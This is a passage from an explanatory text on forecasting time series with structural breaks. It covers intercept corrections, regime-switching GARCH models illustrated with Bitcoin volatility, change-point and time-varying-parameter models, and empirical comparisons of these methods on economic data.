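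Correcting a forecast by the latest error, or by the average of the latest four, is never worthwhile for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. Shifts in economic growth or inflation can exceed one standard deviation of the quarterly noise, whereas shifts in a share's average daily return are nearly always a small fraction of its daily volatility. The correction therefore suits economic forecasts much better than forecasts of returns.

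### Forecasting from a differenced model

Another way to remove an outdated mean is to take differences of the fitted model, so that it forecasts the change in the series from the previous change. For an AR(1) this gives

forecast = yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

This forecast has no intercept, so a shift in the intercept can no longer bias it once the shift has reached the data. Castle and colleagues show that adding the latest error to the old forecast gives the same result. The old forecast is c + φyₜ and the latest error is yₜ − c − φyₜ₋₁, so c cancels in their sum, leaving yₜ + φ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁).

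In the earlier example, where the mean moves from 2 to 4, the series reaches 3 one period after the break and 3.5 a period later. From 3, the old model forecasts 2.5, a random walk forecasts 3, and the differenced model forecasts 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 3.5, the correct value.

If there is no break, the differenced model's mean squared forecast error is twice the original model's, while the random walk's is only a third higher than the original's. The differenced model adapts to a break faster than the random walk, but its forecasts are noisier. It also keeps the slope estimated from the old data, so it works best if the dynamics have not changed.

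Castle and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that include both an average growth rate and a long-run level. Full differencing replaces each of these with its latest value, but the forecaster can reduce the noise by using an average over the last two or four periods instead. If the averages cover the whole sample, the forecast is the same as the original model's.

### Output and unemployment after 2008

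Clements and Hendry (1996) showed in *Intercept corrections and structural change* that, after a break, models in differences can forecast better than models that return to a long-run level. They also showed that intercept corrections can improve forecasts from the second kind of model, but with a larger error variance. Castle and colleagues later tested this on the 2008 recession. They estimated models of British output on data up to 2007 and made 14 quarterly forecasts of year-on-year growth. They also forecast British unemployment for each year from 2009 to 2014, using annual data from 1865 onwards.

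The table gives the RMSFE, in percentage points, of one-step-ahead forecasts. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several series from each other's past values, and an equilibrium-correction model pulls a series back towards a long-run relationship with another variable.

| Series and model | As fitted | Corrected or differenced |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, autoregression | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Output growth, VAR | 2.04 | 1.14 |
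| Unemployment, VAR | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, VAR with past breaks marked | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Unemployment, equilibrium-correction model | 1.08 | 1.37 |

For output growth, correcting the autoregression cut its error by more than 40%. Repeating the latest growth rate gave an RMSFE of 1.61, hardly better than the uncorrected autoregression, so the old model's estimate of the dynamics was worth keeping.

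The gain is larger than the rule for a constant bias would predict. The autoregression's forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the variations around the average had been independent, adding the latest error would have made the forecasts slightly worse. The correction helped because successive errors had a correlation of roughly 0.7. They were correlated because the recession unfolded over several quarters and because each figure for growth over the previous year shares three of its four quarters with the next. Errors in daily return forecasts have almost no such correlation.

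For unemployment, correction raised the RMSFE by 22% to 43%. In theory, an unnecessary correction doubles the MSFE, which raises the RMSFE by 41%. Output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the models already forecast unemployment well. Castle and colleagues found that in 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when unemployment did shift, the methods designed to adapt to a shift forecast better than the uncorrected models.

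There were only 14 forecasts of output and six of unemployment. The output forecasts also used figures published in July 2011 throughout, not the first estimates that forecasters had at the time. Errors in a first estimate directly affect the correction.

An unusual latest figure may also be a measurement error instead of a break. The forecaster should carry the latest forecast error forward after a break but ignore it after a measurement error. More frequent data and later revisions can help show which it is, but only after a few periods.

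Castle and colleagues also discuss modelling a break while it unfolds, for example by assuming that the series follows a smooth curve to its new level. The forecaster has to assume the curve's shape and estimate the curve from a handful of observations. Castle and colleagues report that, after a location shift, this method is not much better than simple corrections.

Corrections can also make forecasts worse if the old regime returns. If a market crash lasts three months and calm then resumes, the first forecast after the crash is still adjusted for an error made during the crash, so it is too pessimistic, while the original model would have been right.

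## Regime-switching and change-point models

Forecasters can use a model that allows its parameters to change from the start, instead of correcting a forecast after a break. A regime-switching model has several sets of parameters and a rule for moving between them, so an old regime can return. A change-point model moves from each regime to a new one and never goes back. A time-varying-parameter model changes its parameters a little every period.

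### How Hamilton's model works

The econometrician James Hamilton introduced the standard regime-switching model in 1989. He described the growth of US output as switching between two processes, expansion and contraction (*Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH*, 2026). A Markov chain governs the switches, so the probability of each regime in the next period depends only on the current regime.

The forecaster sees the returns but not the regime, and so works with a probability for each regime. Suppose the regimes are calm and turbulent. Call the probability that a calm day follows a calm day p₁₁, and the probability that a turbulent day follows a turbulent day p₂₂. The Hamilton filter then repeats three steps:

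1. Predict the next regime. If today is calm with probability q, tomorrow is calm with probability p₁₁q + (1 − p₂₂)(1 − q).
2. When tomorrow's return arrives, multiply each regime's predicted probability by the likelihood of that return in that regime. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Use the updated probabilities to predict the regime for the day after, and average the two regimes' forecasts with those predictions as weights.

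Hamilton's model has a fixed set of regimes and uses data from all past spells of a regime to estimate how returns behave in it. Analysts usually choose the parameter values that make the whole series of returns most likely. Adams and MacKay's method updates its probabilities as Hamilton's model does, but it treats every new regime as unknown.

### One cycle with Bitcoin returns

*Regime changes in Bitcoin GARCH volatility dynamics* (Ardia, Bluteau and Rüede, 2019) fits a regime-switching GARCH model to daily Bitcoin returns from August 2011 to March 2018. It estimates an annual volatility of 26% in the calm regime and 202% in the turbulent one, or about 1.4% and 10.6% a day, since Bitcoin trades every day of the year. The probability of staying in the same regime from one day to the next is estimated at 0.94 for the calm regime and 0.93 for the turbulent one.

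Their model lets volatility vary within each regime, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it is constant there and that returns are normal with a mean of zero. If yesterday was certainly calm, today is calm with probability 0.94, so the variance forecast is 0.94 × 1.38² + 0.06 × 10.6² = 8.5, a volatility of 2.9%.

Bitcoin then moves by 5%. That is 3.6 standard deviations in the calm regime but only about half of one in the turbulent regime, so the move is about 83 times as likely in the turbulent regime. The probability of calm falls to

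0.94 / (0.94 + 0.06 × 83) = 0.16

The prediction for the next day is 0.94 × 0.16 + 0.07 × 0.84 = 0.21. The table continues the example with two quiet days.

| Day | Return | Probability of calm before the return | Probability of calm after it | Volatility forecast for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.21 | 0.66 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.64 | 0.93 | 3.9% |

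A move of more than about 2.8% in either direction raises the probability of turbulence, and a smaller move lowers it. The forecast reacts to a single day's move and recovers within a few days. In a single GARCH model with persistence near one, the same shock would affect the forecast for weeks.

A mixture of regimes also has fatter tails than a normal distribution with the same volatility. Before the 5% move, a normal distribution with a volatility of 2.9% would give a one-day VaR at the 1% level of 6.8%. The mixture gives 10.3%, because almost all losses that large occur in the turbulent regime, which has a 6% probability. After the move, the mixture's VaR rises to 23.7%.

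The example overstates how much one bad day should change the regime probabilities. Ardia and colleagues use fat-tailed distributions, and their tail estimate for the calm regime implies that large moves are fairly common there. With fat-tailed distributions in both regimes, ignoring skewness, the 5% move would lower the probability of calm to about 0.46 instead of 0.16. The effect of one bad day therefore depends on how common outliers are in the model's calm regime.

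The filter is much worse at detecting changes in average returns. If a share's average daily return is +0.2% in one regime and −0.1% in the other, with a volatility of 1% in both, a one-day loss of 2% would lower the probability of the higher-return regime only from 0.94 to 0.89.

### How long regimes last and how forecasts fade

If a regime continues each day with probability p, it lasts 1/(1 − p) days on average. The Bitcoin estimates give about 17 days for the calm regime and 14 for the turbulent one. In the long run, the market is calm on 0.07/(0.06 + 0.07) = 54% of days.

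Forecasts for later days move towards this long-run mix. As Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models*, show, the gap between the predicted probability and its long-run value shrinks each period by the factor p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1. Here that is 0.87, so half the gap closes in five days. After the 5% move, the forecasts are:

| Days ahead | Probability of turbulence | Volatility forecast |
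|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 63% | 8.4% |
| 21 | 48% | 7.4% |
| Long run | 46% | 7.3% |

Three weeks ahead, the forecast barely reflects the current state of the market, so knowing the current regime helps only if that regime lasts much longer than the forecast horizon.

The long-run figure of 7.3% a day is about 139% a year, but Bitcoin's actual volatility in the sample was 102%. The simplification causes this error because its 202% estimate is the level volatility would approach if the turbulent regime never ended, and turbulent spells usually end long before volatility gets that high. The full model, in which volatility moves within each regime, gives 91%, and a model with only one regime gives 73%.

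### Switching between GARCH models

Combining regime switching with GARCH, as Klaassen did for exchange rates, can make a model hard to estimate. Today's variance depends on yesterday's variance, which depends on yesterday's regime and the variance of the day before, and so on back to the first day. With two regimes, there are more than a billion possible sequences of regimes after 30 days.

Gray avoided tracking every possible sequence of past regimes in 1996 by averaging the variance over the regimes at each time step. Haas and colleagues proposed in 2004 running a separate GARCH model for each regime on the same returns and switching between them. This is fast, but when the regime changes, the new regime's variance does not start from the old regime's last level. *Multi-Scale Markov Switching GARCH*, which fits separate models to three time scales of the same market, keeps that limitation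 to make computation easier.

Ardia and colleagues used the 2004 approach to compare 18 models, which combined one, two or three regimes with two kinds of GARCH equation and three distributions for the shocks. The best model over the whole sample, by a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity, had two regimes and a skewed, fat-tailed distribution. The regimes accounted for only a little of the apparent persistence of volatility. The autocorrelations of squared returns implied by the model, summed over 50 days, fell from 2.88 with one regime to 2.60 with two, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the difference.

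### Value-at-Risk forecasts for Bitcoin

They then forecast one-day VaR for 1,355 days, from June 2014 to March 2018. Each forecast used the previous 1,000 returns, and they re-estimated the parameters every ten days. Losses should exceed a good VaR forecast at the stated rate, and the exceedances should not cluster. They checked this with two standard tests, and the table counts the models whose forecasts neither test rejected at the 5% significance level.

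| Number of regimes | 1% VaR | 5% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6, one borderline |
| Two | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6, one borderline |
| Three | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The 1% results clearly favour switching, and the 5% results favour it less strongly. The 1% tests are not very demanding, because a correct forecast would be exceeded only about 14 times in 1,355 days. Any count from about 7 to 21 is compatible with a true rate of 1%, so a model could understate the risk considerably and still pass. The failure of all six single-regime models is therefore stronger evidence than the success of the others.

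### Evidence against switching for Bitcoin

Koch, Jeleskovic and Younas (2024), in *Modelling and Predicting the Conditional Variance of Bitcoin Daily Returns*, reached a less favourable result. They note that Caporale and Zekokh, who fitted 1,176 models to each of four cryptocurrencies in 2019, also found that two regimes gave the best VaR forecasts. But Koch and colleagues forecast the variance itself and compared switching GARCH with stochastic volatility models.

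In a GARCH model, past returns determine today's variance exactly. In a stochastic volatility model, the variance also has its own random shocks, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the returns. Koch and colleagues tried one version that models the variance and another that models its square root, the volatility.

They used Bitcoin returns from April 2013 to June 2019 and forecast the last 20%, about 450 days. The table gives the average quasi-likelihood loss, which penalizes a variance forecast that is too low more than one that is too high. Lower values are better.

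| Forecast | Expanding window | Rolling window of 800 days |
|---|---|---|
| Switching GARCH, regimes combined | 3.20 to 3.34 | 2.97 to 3.02 |
| Switching GARCH, one regime's variance alone | 2.22 to 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.34 |
| Stochastic volatility, variance version | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| Stochastic volatility, volatility version | 2.16 | 4.15 |

Koch and colleagues conclude that stochastic volatility models forecast better, and that a simple, highly persistent GARCH model may be second best. Both conclusions need care, because the mean squared and mean absolute errors of the combined switching forecasts were about as low as those of the stochastic volatility forecasts, or slightly lower. The stochastic volatility estimates also depended heavily on the starting values of the search, and the volatility version broke down with the rolling window.

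The "simple GARCH" in this comparison is one regime's variance from the switching model, not a single-regime model fitted separately. The more volatile regime had the lowest loss with the expanding window and the calmer one with the rolling window, so nobody could have known beforehand which to use. Still, the regime probabilities made the forecasts worse over those 450 days. The combined forecast lies between the two regimes' variances every day, so its average loss can be higher than both of theirs only if its weights leaned towards the wrong regime on the days that mattered most.

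The choice of model may matter less outside cryptocurrencies. Koch and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Fleming and Kirby, which found that stochastic volatility models forecast exchange rates and share indices slightly better than GARCH, but not by enough to matter economically.

### Why the right model can forecast badly

Regime-switching models have often fitted past data well but forecast poorly. Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, explain that even the true model can have a higher mean squared forecast error than a random walk when forecasting exchange rates, because the forecaster will sometimes misjudge the next regime.

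A simple version of the argument has two regimes whose average returns differ by d. The first regime covers a share π of all periods. A forecaster who always predicts the overall average, as a random walk with drift does, adds π(1 − π)d² to the MSFE. A forecaster who picks the next regime and predicts its average is wrong by d whenever the pick is wrong. If that happens in a share e of periods, it adds ed². Picking the regime is therefore worse if

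e > π(1 − π)

The right-hand side is at most 0.25, so the forecaster has to pick correctly more than 75% of the time when the regimes are equally common, and more often than that when they are not.

With the Bitcoin staying probabilities, a forecaster who knew today's regime for certain and assumed it would continue would cross that limit about five days ahead. Averaging over the regimes with correct probabilities, as Hamilton's filter does, avoids losing to the random walk. One day ahead, it removes 76% of the error that comes from not knowing the regime, but this falls to 25% five days ahead and 6% ten days ahead.

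Bessec and Bouabdallah measured how much a switching model improves forecasts when the data are simulated from a switching model. They chose parameters close to Hamilton's estimates for US output and simulated 2,000 series of 200 observations for each case. One period ahead, the switching model's RMSFE was 2% to 7% lower than a plain autoregression's. Four periods ahead the gain was at most 2%, and after eight periods there was none.

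They also split the forecast errors by source. Misjudged future regimes accounted for about 60% of the total on average, and errors in the estimated parameters for 10% to 15%. Uncertainty about the current regime hardly mattered, but that result depends on the simulated data, in which the shift between regimes was at least four times the noise parameter. For average share returns, the shift is a small fraction of the noise, so uncertainty about the current regime would matter a great deal.

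### Regimes that are clear only in hindsight

Charts of past regimes usually look much more convincing than the evidence forecasters had at the time. Analysts usually plot smoothed probabilities, which use the whole sample, including later returns. On any given day, a forecaster has only the filtered probability, which uses returns up to that day.

In the Bitcoin example, the filtered probability that day 1 was calm was 0.16. The smoothed probability, which also uses the two quiet days that followed, is 0.65. A chart drawn on day 3 would show a calm market with one outlier, but on day 1 the forecaster expected a volatility of 9.4%. Ardia and colleagues plot smoothed probabilities to show how persistent Bitcoin's regimes were, but their VaR forecasts could not use later data in this way.

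### How many regimes?

The number of regimes is also uncertain, and the number that fits best may not forecast best. For Bitcoin, Ardia and colleagues found that two regimes gave the best fit and three gave the most accurate VaR forecasts. Chappell (2018), in *Regime heteroskedasticity in Bitcoin*, compared models with two to seven regimes on daily data from April 2014 to May 2018 and preferred five. An earlier study by Molnár and Thies sorted Bitcoin's history into seven volatility regimes.

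Some of these regimes probably make up for a model that describes returns poorly within each regime. In Ardia and colleagues' comparison, a third regime improved the fit only when the shocks had a normal distribution, because the model then needed it to produce enough extreme returns. More regimes also mean more parameters. Two regimes need two switching probabilities, five need 20 and seven need 42, and some of the switches may have happened only once or twice in the data. Chappell reduced the number of parameters by setting switching probabilities close to zero to exactly zero.

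The frequency of the data also matters. Es-snibi and Guelmamen (2026), in *Political Communication and Cryptocurrency Volatility*, fitted a two-regime model to 74,388 hourly Bitcoin returns from August 2017 to February 2026. The calm regime lasts about eight hours on average and the turbulent regime about four, compared with 17 and 14 days in the daily study. These hourly durations imply that half the information about the current regime is lost in an hour and a half. Such a model can help a trader forecast the next few hours, but by the next day its forecast is the long-run mix of the two regimes.

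The study's main question was whether Donald Trump's social media posts affect volatility. Volatility was higher in hours with more hostile posts about markets or crypto, by the same proportion in both regimes. The posts did not seem to cause switches, since the pattern of regimes was almost unchanged during 14 months without relevant posts. That supports treating the switches as random, at least with respect to this kind of news.

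### Borrowing data from other regimes

Forecasters usually estimate each regime's parameters almost entirely from data in that regime. Boot and Pick (2014), in *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models*, show that this wastes data for the same reason that discarding all pre-break data does. If forecasters knew the regime of every past observation, the best weights on those observations would be the same as after a structural break with a known date.

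Suppose that 5 of 50 observations come from the regime that will hold next period. If the regimes' means differ by half a standard deviation of the noise, giving some weight to the other 45 observations lowers the mean squared forecast error by 7%. If the means differ by two standard deviations, the reduction is only 0.8%.

With three regimes, the best forecast can weight all observations equally, even when the forecaster knows for certain which regime comes next. This happens when the next period belongs to the middle regime and the biases from the regimes on either side cancel.

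*Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), a summary of this research, uses that result to explain much of the poor forecasting record. Many comparisons mainly covered the Great Moderation, the period of steady US growth that began in the mid-1980s. If growth was then in a middle regime, a model without regimes was bound to do well.

In practice, forecasters don't know for certain which regime each past observation came from; they have only probabilities. Boot and Pick found that weights on past observations that account for this uncertainty improve forecasts even in large samples, especially when the regimes differ a lot and the probabilities are far from certain. In forecasts of US output growth over 124 quarters, these weights were significantly more accurate than the usual switching forecast and also beat a range of models without regimes.

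### Change-point models that expect new breaks

A regime-switching model can only forecast regimes that appeared in the data used to fit it. In the simplified Bitcoin model, the volatility forecast always stays between 1.38% and 10.6%. If new investors make Bitcoin permanently calmer, the model will keep assigning a probability to a turbulent regime that no longer exists.

Change-point models allow for regimes that never return. In the version Siddhartha Chib proposed in 1998, the process either stays in its current regime or moves to the next one, and the analyst fixes the number of regimes beforehand. Once the process reaches the last regime, it stays there. This works for describing the past, but a forecast from the model assumes there will be no more breaks.

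*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) allows for new breaks during the forecast period. Its model treats the parameters of all regimes as draws from one common distribution, which it estimates from the past regimes and how long they lasted. The forecast averages over the possibility that the current regime continues and the possibility that a break occurs, in which case the next regime's parameters come from the common distribution.

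Suppose a share is now in a regime with an average daily return of −0.1%, breaks happen on 0.4% of days, and the average daily return across regimes is 0.05%. The chance of no break within 30 days is 89%, so the forecast return for day 30 is 0.89 × (−0.1) + 0.11 × 0.05 = −0.083%. Over 250 days the chance of no break falls to 37%, and the forecast return for day 250 is −0.005%. At longer horizons, the current regime has less weight in the forecast, and the range of likely outcomes is wider because the next regime is unknown.

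Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to US Treasury bill rates, where it forecast better than methods that ignore breaks. In the 2004 working-paper version, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann report that the gains were largest at long horizons, as one would expect, since a new break is more likely over a long horizon. The method needs several past breaks to learn from. With only one or two, the common distribution depends mostly on the forecaster's initial assumptions.

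Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, instead assume that each regime's parameters equal the previous regime's plus a random change, because they argue that the most recent regimes should have the most influence on the next one. In the share example, the forecast would stay at −0.1% at every horizon, and only the range of outcomes would widen. The two assumptions lead to very different long-range forecasts, and a few past breaks aren't enough to tell which is right. The first is better suited to interest rates that tend to return to familiar levels, and the second to a growth rate that drifts away from its past.

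Koop and Potter also drop the assumption that a regime is equally likely to end in any period, however long it has lasted. That assumption makes one period the most likely length of any regime. They instead let each regime have its own typical length, drawn from a common distribution, so a regime can become more likely to end the longer it lasts. Their model treats the number of breaks as unknown and allows some to fall after the end of the sample.

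One study fitted a multiple-break model to quarterly US output growth and inflation from 1947 to 2004. For output growth, the model let only the volatility change and found about 40 regimes, averaging about six quarters each. A model limited to one break put it around 1984 and missed an earlier decline in volatility that had reversed in the late 1960s. For inflation, the one-break model put the break near the start of the sample and missed the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. It also gave a narrower forecast range for the next quarter's inflation than the multiple-break model, because it did not allow for another break.

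This comparison concerns how well the models describe the data, not how accurately they forecast. *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) is the published version.

### A small break every period

Forty regimes in 57 years is closer to constant change than to occasional breaks. A time-varying-parameter model goes all the way and has a break in every period, but a small one. In its simplest form, each observation is the current mean plus noise, and the mean takes a small random step each period:

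yₜ = μₜ + eₜ, μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Forecasters estimate the mean with the Kalman filter, which adjusts the estimate each period by a fraction K of the latest forecast error. If the steps in the mean are 5% as large as the noise, K settles at about 0.05, so a forecast that was 2 too low raises the estimate by 0.1. This is the same as exponential weighting with γ = 0.95. The Kalman filter is more useful in regressions with several coefficients, where each coefficient can change at its own rate.

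If the mean suddenly shifts, the estimate covers only half the distance in 14 periods. A larger K would adapt faster but would also follow more of the noise. The lecture notes of Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, cover a result by the economist Philippe Goulet Coulombe that helps explain this slowness: time-varying-parameter models are equivalent to ridge regressions, which penalize the squares of certain coefficients. In the simple model, estimating the whole path of the mean amounts to choosing the values that minimize

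Σ(yₜ − μₜ)² + κΣ(μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²

where κ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the steps. With steps 5% as large as the noise, κ is 400. A single jump of 1 then incurs a penalty of 400, but ten steps of 0.1 incur a penalty of only 40. The model therefore turns a sudden break into a gradual change, and its estimate starts to move before the break and finishes moving after it.

### Threshold models

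In a threshold model, the regime depends on an observed variable. For example, a series may follow one autoregression when last month's return was above some value r and another when it was below. The forecaster then knows the next regime without needing a filter. Forecasters usually estimate r by trying many values and keeping the one that gives the lowest squared error, as in the search for a break date. A structural break is a threshold model in which the observed variable is the date.

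One of the GARCH equations that Ardia and colleagues used has a threshold at zero, so gains and losses can affect volatility differently. For shares, losses usually raise volatility more than gains of the same size. In their single-regime model of Bitcoin, gains raised it more, with a coefficient on the squared return of 0.22 after a gain and 0.15 after a loss.

A threshold model's advantage lasts only as long as the forecaster can observe the variable that determines the regime. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster must predict whether that variable will cross the threshold, and faces the same uncertainty about future regimes as in Hamilton's model. Chappell describes a 2017 model by Chang and colleagues that combines the two approaches. The regime depends on whether a hidden factor is above or below a threshold, and the shocks that move the series can also move the factor. A crash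 can then make a switch to the turbulent regime more likely, whereas in Hamilton's model it only changes the forecaster's estimate of the current regime.

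## Which methods have forecast best

Every method described so far has forecast some series well. Researchers can compare the methods more fairly by running many of them on many series under the same rules. The largest such comparisons use economic data, including share prices, exchange rates and interest rates.

### Widespread instability, small gains

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Times Series Relations* (1994 working paper, journal article 1996), Stock and Watson examined 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993. They fitted an autoregression to each series and a model for each of the 5,700 ways of using one series to help predict another.

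A sup-Wald test found instability in half of the autoregressions at the 5% level, including those for every interest rate and inflation measure. At the 10% level, the same test found instability in about 60% of the two-series models, and a test for drifting coefficients found it in more than 70%. Many of the estimated break dates fell in 1974–75 and 1980–81.

Stock and Watson then compared sixteen models on one-month-ahead forecasts for 1979–1993. Eight models used only the past values of the series, and eight added a predictor. Each group of eight contained:

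- a model estimated once, on data up to 1978
- a model re-estimated every month on an expanding window
- two models with rolling windows, of ten and twenty years
- four models whose coefficients drifted at different speeds

In 57% of the 5,700 cases, a model estimated once or on an expanding window had the lowest mean squared forecast error. Models that combined a predictor with drifting coefficients were best in only 10% of the cases, and no single model was best in more than 17%.

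Re-estimating the autoregression as new data arrived was worthwhile. When the model was estimated only once, its mean squared forecast error was up to 15.8% higher than with an expanding window, and never more than 4.1% lower. Rolling windows and drifting coefficients, which adapt faster, typically failed to beat the expanding window and gave less protection against very bad forecasts.

Testing for instability first would not have helped a forecaster choose a model, because the adaptive models did about as well where a test on the pre-1979 data found instability as they did overall.

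The added predictors were statistically significant in 58% of cases over the full sample, but with an expanding window they improved the forecasts in only 38%. Stock and Watson take the gap as further evidence of instability. Estimation error probably explains part of it, because each predictor entered with six lags, adding six coefficients to estimate. A predictor just useful enough to offset that extra error would still be statistically significant in about half of all samples.

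### Sixty series and models that expect breaks

In Stock and Watson's comparison, only the models with drifting coefficients treated change as part of the process. In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) tested newer models of this kind on 39 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2011 and on monthly versions of 21 of them, for 60 series in all.

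The study tested ten versions of four kinds of model. Two kinds were change-point models, based on the work of Pesaran and colleagues and of Koop and Potter. In the third, the parameters either stay the same or take a random step each period, and in the fourth they change every period. The study compared these with models fitted to rolling and expanding windows, and with a model whose mean moves slowly and whose volatility changes. All the forecasts were for dates from 1980 onwards.

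Bauwens and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The RMSFE measures the accuracy of the central forecast only. The predictive likelihood evaluates the whole range of forecast outcomes, using the probability the model gave to the value that occurred. The table gives the share of series in which a break model came first.

| Measure | Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | Quarterly, 4 quarters ahead | Monthly, 1 month ahead | Monthly, 12 months ahead |
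|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSFE | 85% | 77% | 67% | 67% |
| Predictive likelihood | about 20% | about 20% | 5% | 0% |

The first row makes the break models look better than they were, because there were ten of them against seven competitors for the quarterly series and nine for the monthly ones. If all the models had been equally good, with unrelated errors, a break model would have come first in 59% of the quarterly series and 53% of the monthly ones. The gains were also small. In the quarterly series, the best break model's RMSFE was on average 1.3% lower than the best competitor's one quarter ahead and 1.9% lower four quarters ahead, and neither difference was statistically significant.

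The financial series show a pattern that is not visible in the averages. The table gives the RMSFE of the best break model relative to that of the best competitor, so a negative figure means the break model forecast better.

| Quarterly series | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 return | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in the pound–dollar rate | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Federal funds rate | −0.7% | −5.8% |
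| Three-month Treasury bill rate | −3.2% | −5.0% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −3.1% | −4.2% |
| Yield on top-rated corporate bonds | −2.7% | −11.4% |

Break models improved forecasts of interest rates, whose level changes a lot between regimes, but barely improved forecasts of share and currency returns. The change-point models found no break in S&P 500 returns, although the sample included the 2008 crisis. These figures are the best case, because a forecaster in 1980 could not have known which of the ten break models would be most accurate. For the Treasury bill rate, a model with drifting coefficients was most accurate one quarter ahead and a change-point model was most accurate four quarters ahead.

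The second measure reverses the ranking because it also depends on the width of the forecast range. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A forecast with the right centre but a standard deviation of 2 typically gives the actual outcome a probability 27% lower than the correct forecast does. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is typically 55% lower. Neither mistake affects the RMSFE.

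Bauwens and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to such differences in width. Their change-point models forced the coefficients and the volatility to break at the same dates, although in some series probably only the volatility changed. In the quarterly data, a five-year rolling window with one lag ranked first most often. It estimates the size of the noise from recent data only, which was probably an advantage after US economic volatility fell in the mid-1980s.

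The results for 2007 to 2011 alone were broadly similar. Bauwens and colleagues recommend designing a break model for each series instead of applying one automatically to all of them.

### Rolling windows and averages

The economists Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, quoted by Eklund and colleagues, found rolling windows much less successful. Across all their models, variables and horizons, fixed rolling windows and exponential weights consistently ranked among the worst methods. The best included averaging several models' forecasts and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated coefficients towards values set in advance.

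The size of the model may explain much of the disagreement. Estimation error raises the MSFE by roughly the number of coefficients divided by the length of the window. For an AR(1), which has two coefficients, and a window of 40 quarters, the increase is 2/40, or 5%. Clark and McCracken used small vector autoregressions. In one with three variables and four lags, each equation has 13 coefficients, so the increase with the same window is about a third.

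Rossi reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies, in which combined forecasts and Bayesian shrinkage did well for many kinds of variable. Combining helps when the best predictor changes. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, cite a finding by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright that the gap between interest rates predicted US output well in the early 1980s and then stopped doing so, while credit spreads became more useful, especially around the 2007–09 crisis. If a forecaster averages over twenty predictors, each gets a twentieth of the weight, which limits the harm from one that fails but also the benefit from one that works well.

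Including many variables can make changing parameters unnecessary. Rossi describes work by Jan Groen, Richard Paap and Francesco Ravazzolo suggesting that some apparent breaks come from leaving relevant variables out of a small model.

Methods that allow for breaks have a better record of forecasting volatility, as in the exchange-rate comparisons described earlier, although no single method was reliable there either.

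### When the ranking changes during the test

All these comparisons rank methods by their average error over a test period, which can hide a change in which method is better. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, give an example of two wrong models. One in effect fixes a quantity at 0 and the other at 1, while its true value drifts from 0 to 1. The models look equally good on average, but at the end of the sample, when the forecaster has to choose, the second is clearly better.

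Rossi tested whether inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters were biased. Over the whole sample, the usual test found no significant bias in either, with p-values of about 0.8. But both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980, and these errors cancelled out. The same test, repeated in rolling windows, found significant bias in both.

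Forecasters usually compare two forecasts with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, which divides the average difference between the forecasts' losses by its standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the test is too cautious if the expected difference changes over time. In large samples it then almost never gives a false alarm.

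Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, therefore propose two tests of relative performance over time. The fluctuation test suits gradual changes:

1. For each date, subtract one model's squared forecast error from the other's.
2. Average these differences over a rolling window of forecasts, and divide by a measure of their variability.
3. Plot the result for every window, with a critical value that allows for the number of windows.
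4. If the line crosses the critical value, reject the hypothesis that the models were equally good throughout. The place where it crosses shows which model was better, and when.

The one-time reversal test suits a single large switch. It splits the differences at each date in the middle 70% of the test period, each time calculating an F statistic for the hypothesis that the average difference is zero on both sides. It then compares the largest statistic with a critical value, as the sup-F test does for parameters.

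Rossi used the fluctuation test to compare uncovered interest parity with a random walk in forecasting the pound–dollar rate. Over the whole period since 1973, their mean squared forecast errors differ by less than 2%, and tests of average accuracy detect no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that interest parity forecast better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. For the yearly US equity premium, the test detected no period in which the usual predictors beat the historical average.

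Such tests need large differences in accuracy or long windows. In the share example, suppose one forecaster always predicts +0.2% a day and another always predicts −0.1%. After the break, the second forecaster's squared error is lower by 0.09 a day on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.6. Even a test on one window, chosen in advance, would need about 170 days of forecasts for the average result to reach the 5% significance level.

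*Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) reports that the two 2010 tests can have low power, and that their power does not always rise as the change gets larger. It recommends applying the ordinary sup-Wald and double maximum tests to the differences in loss.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

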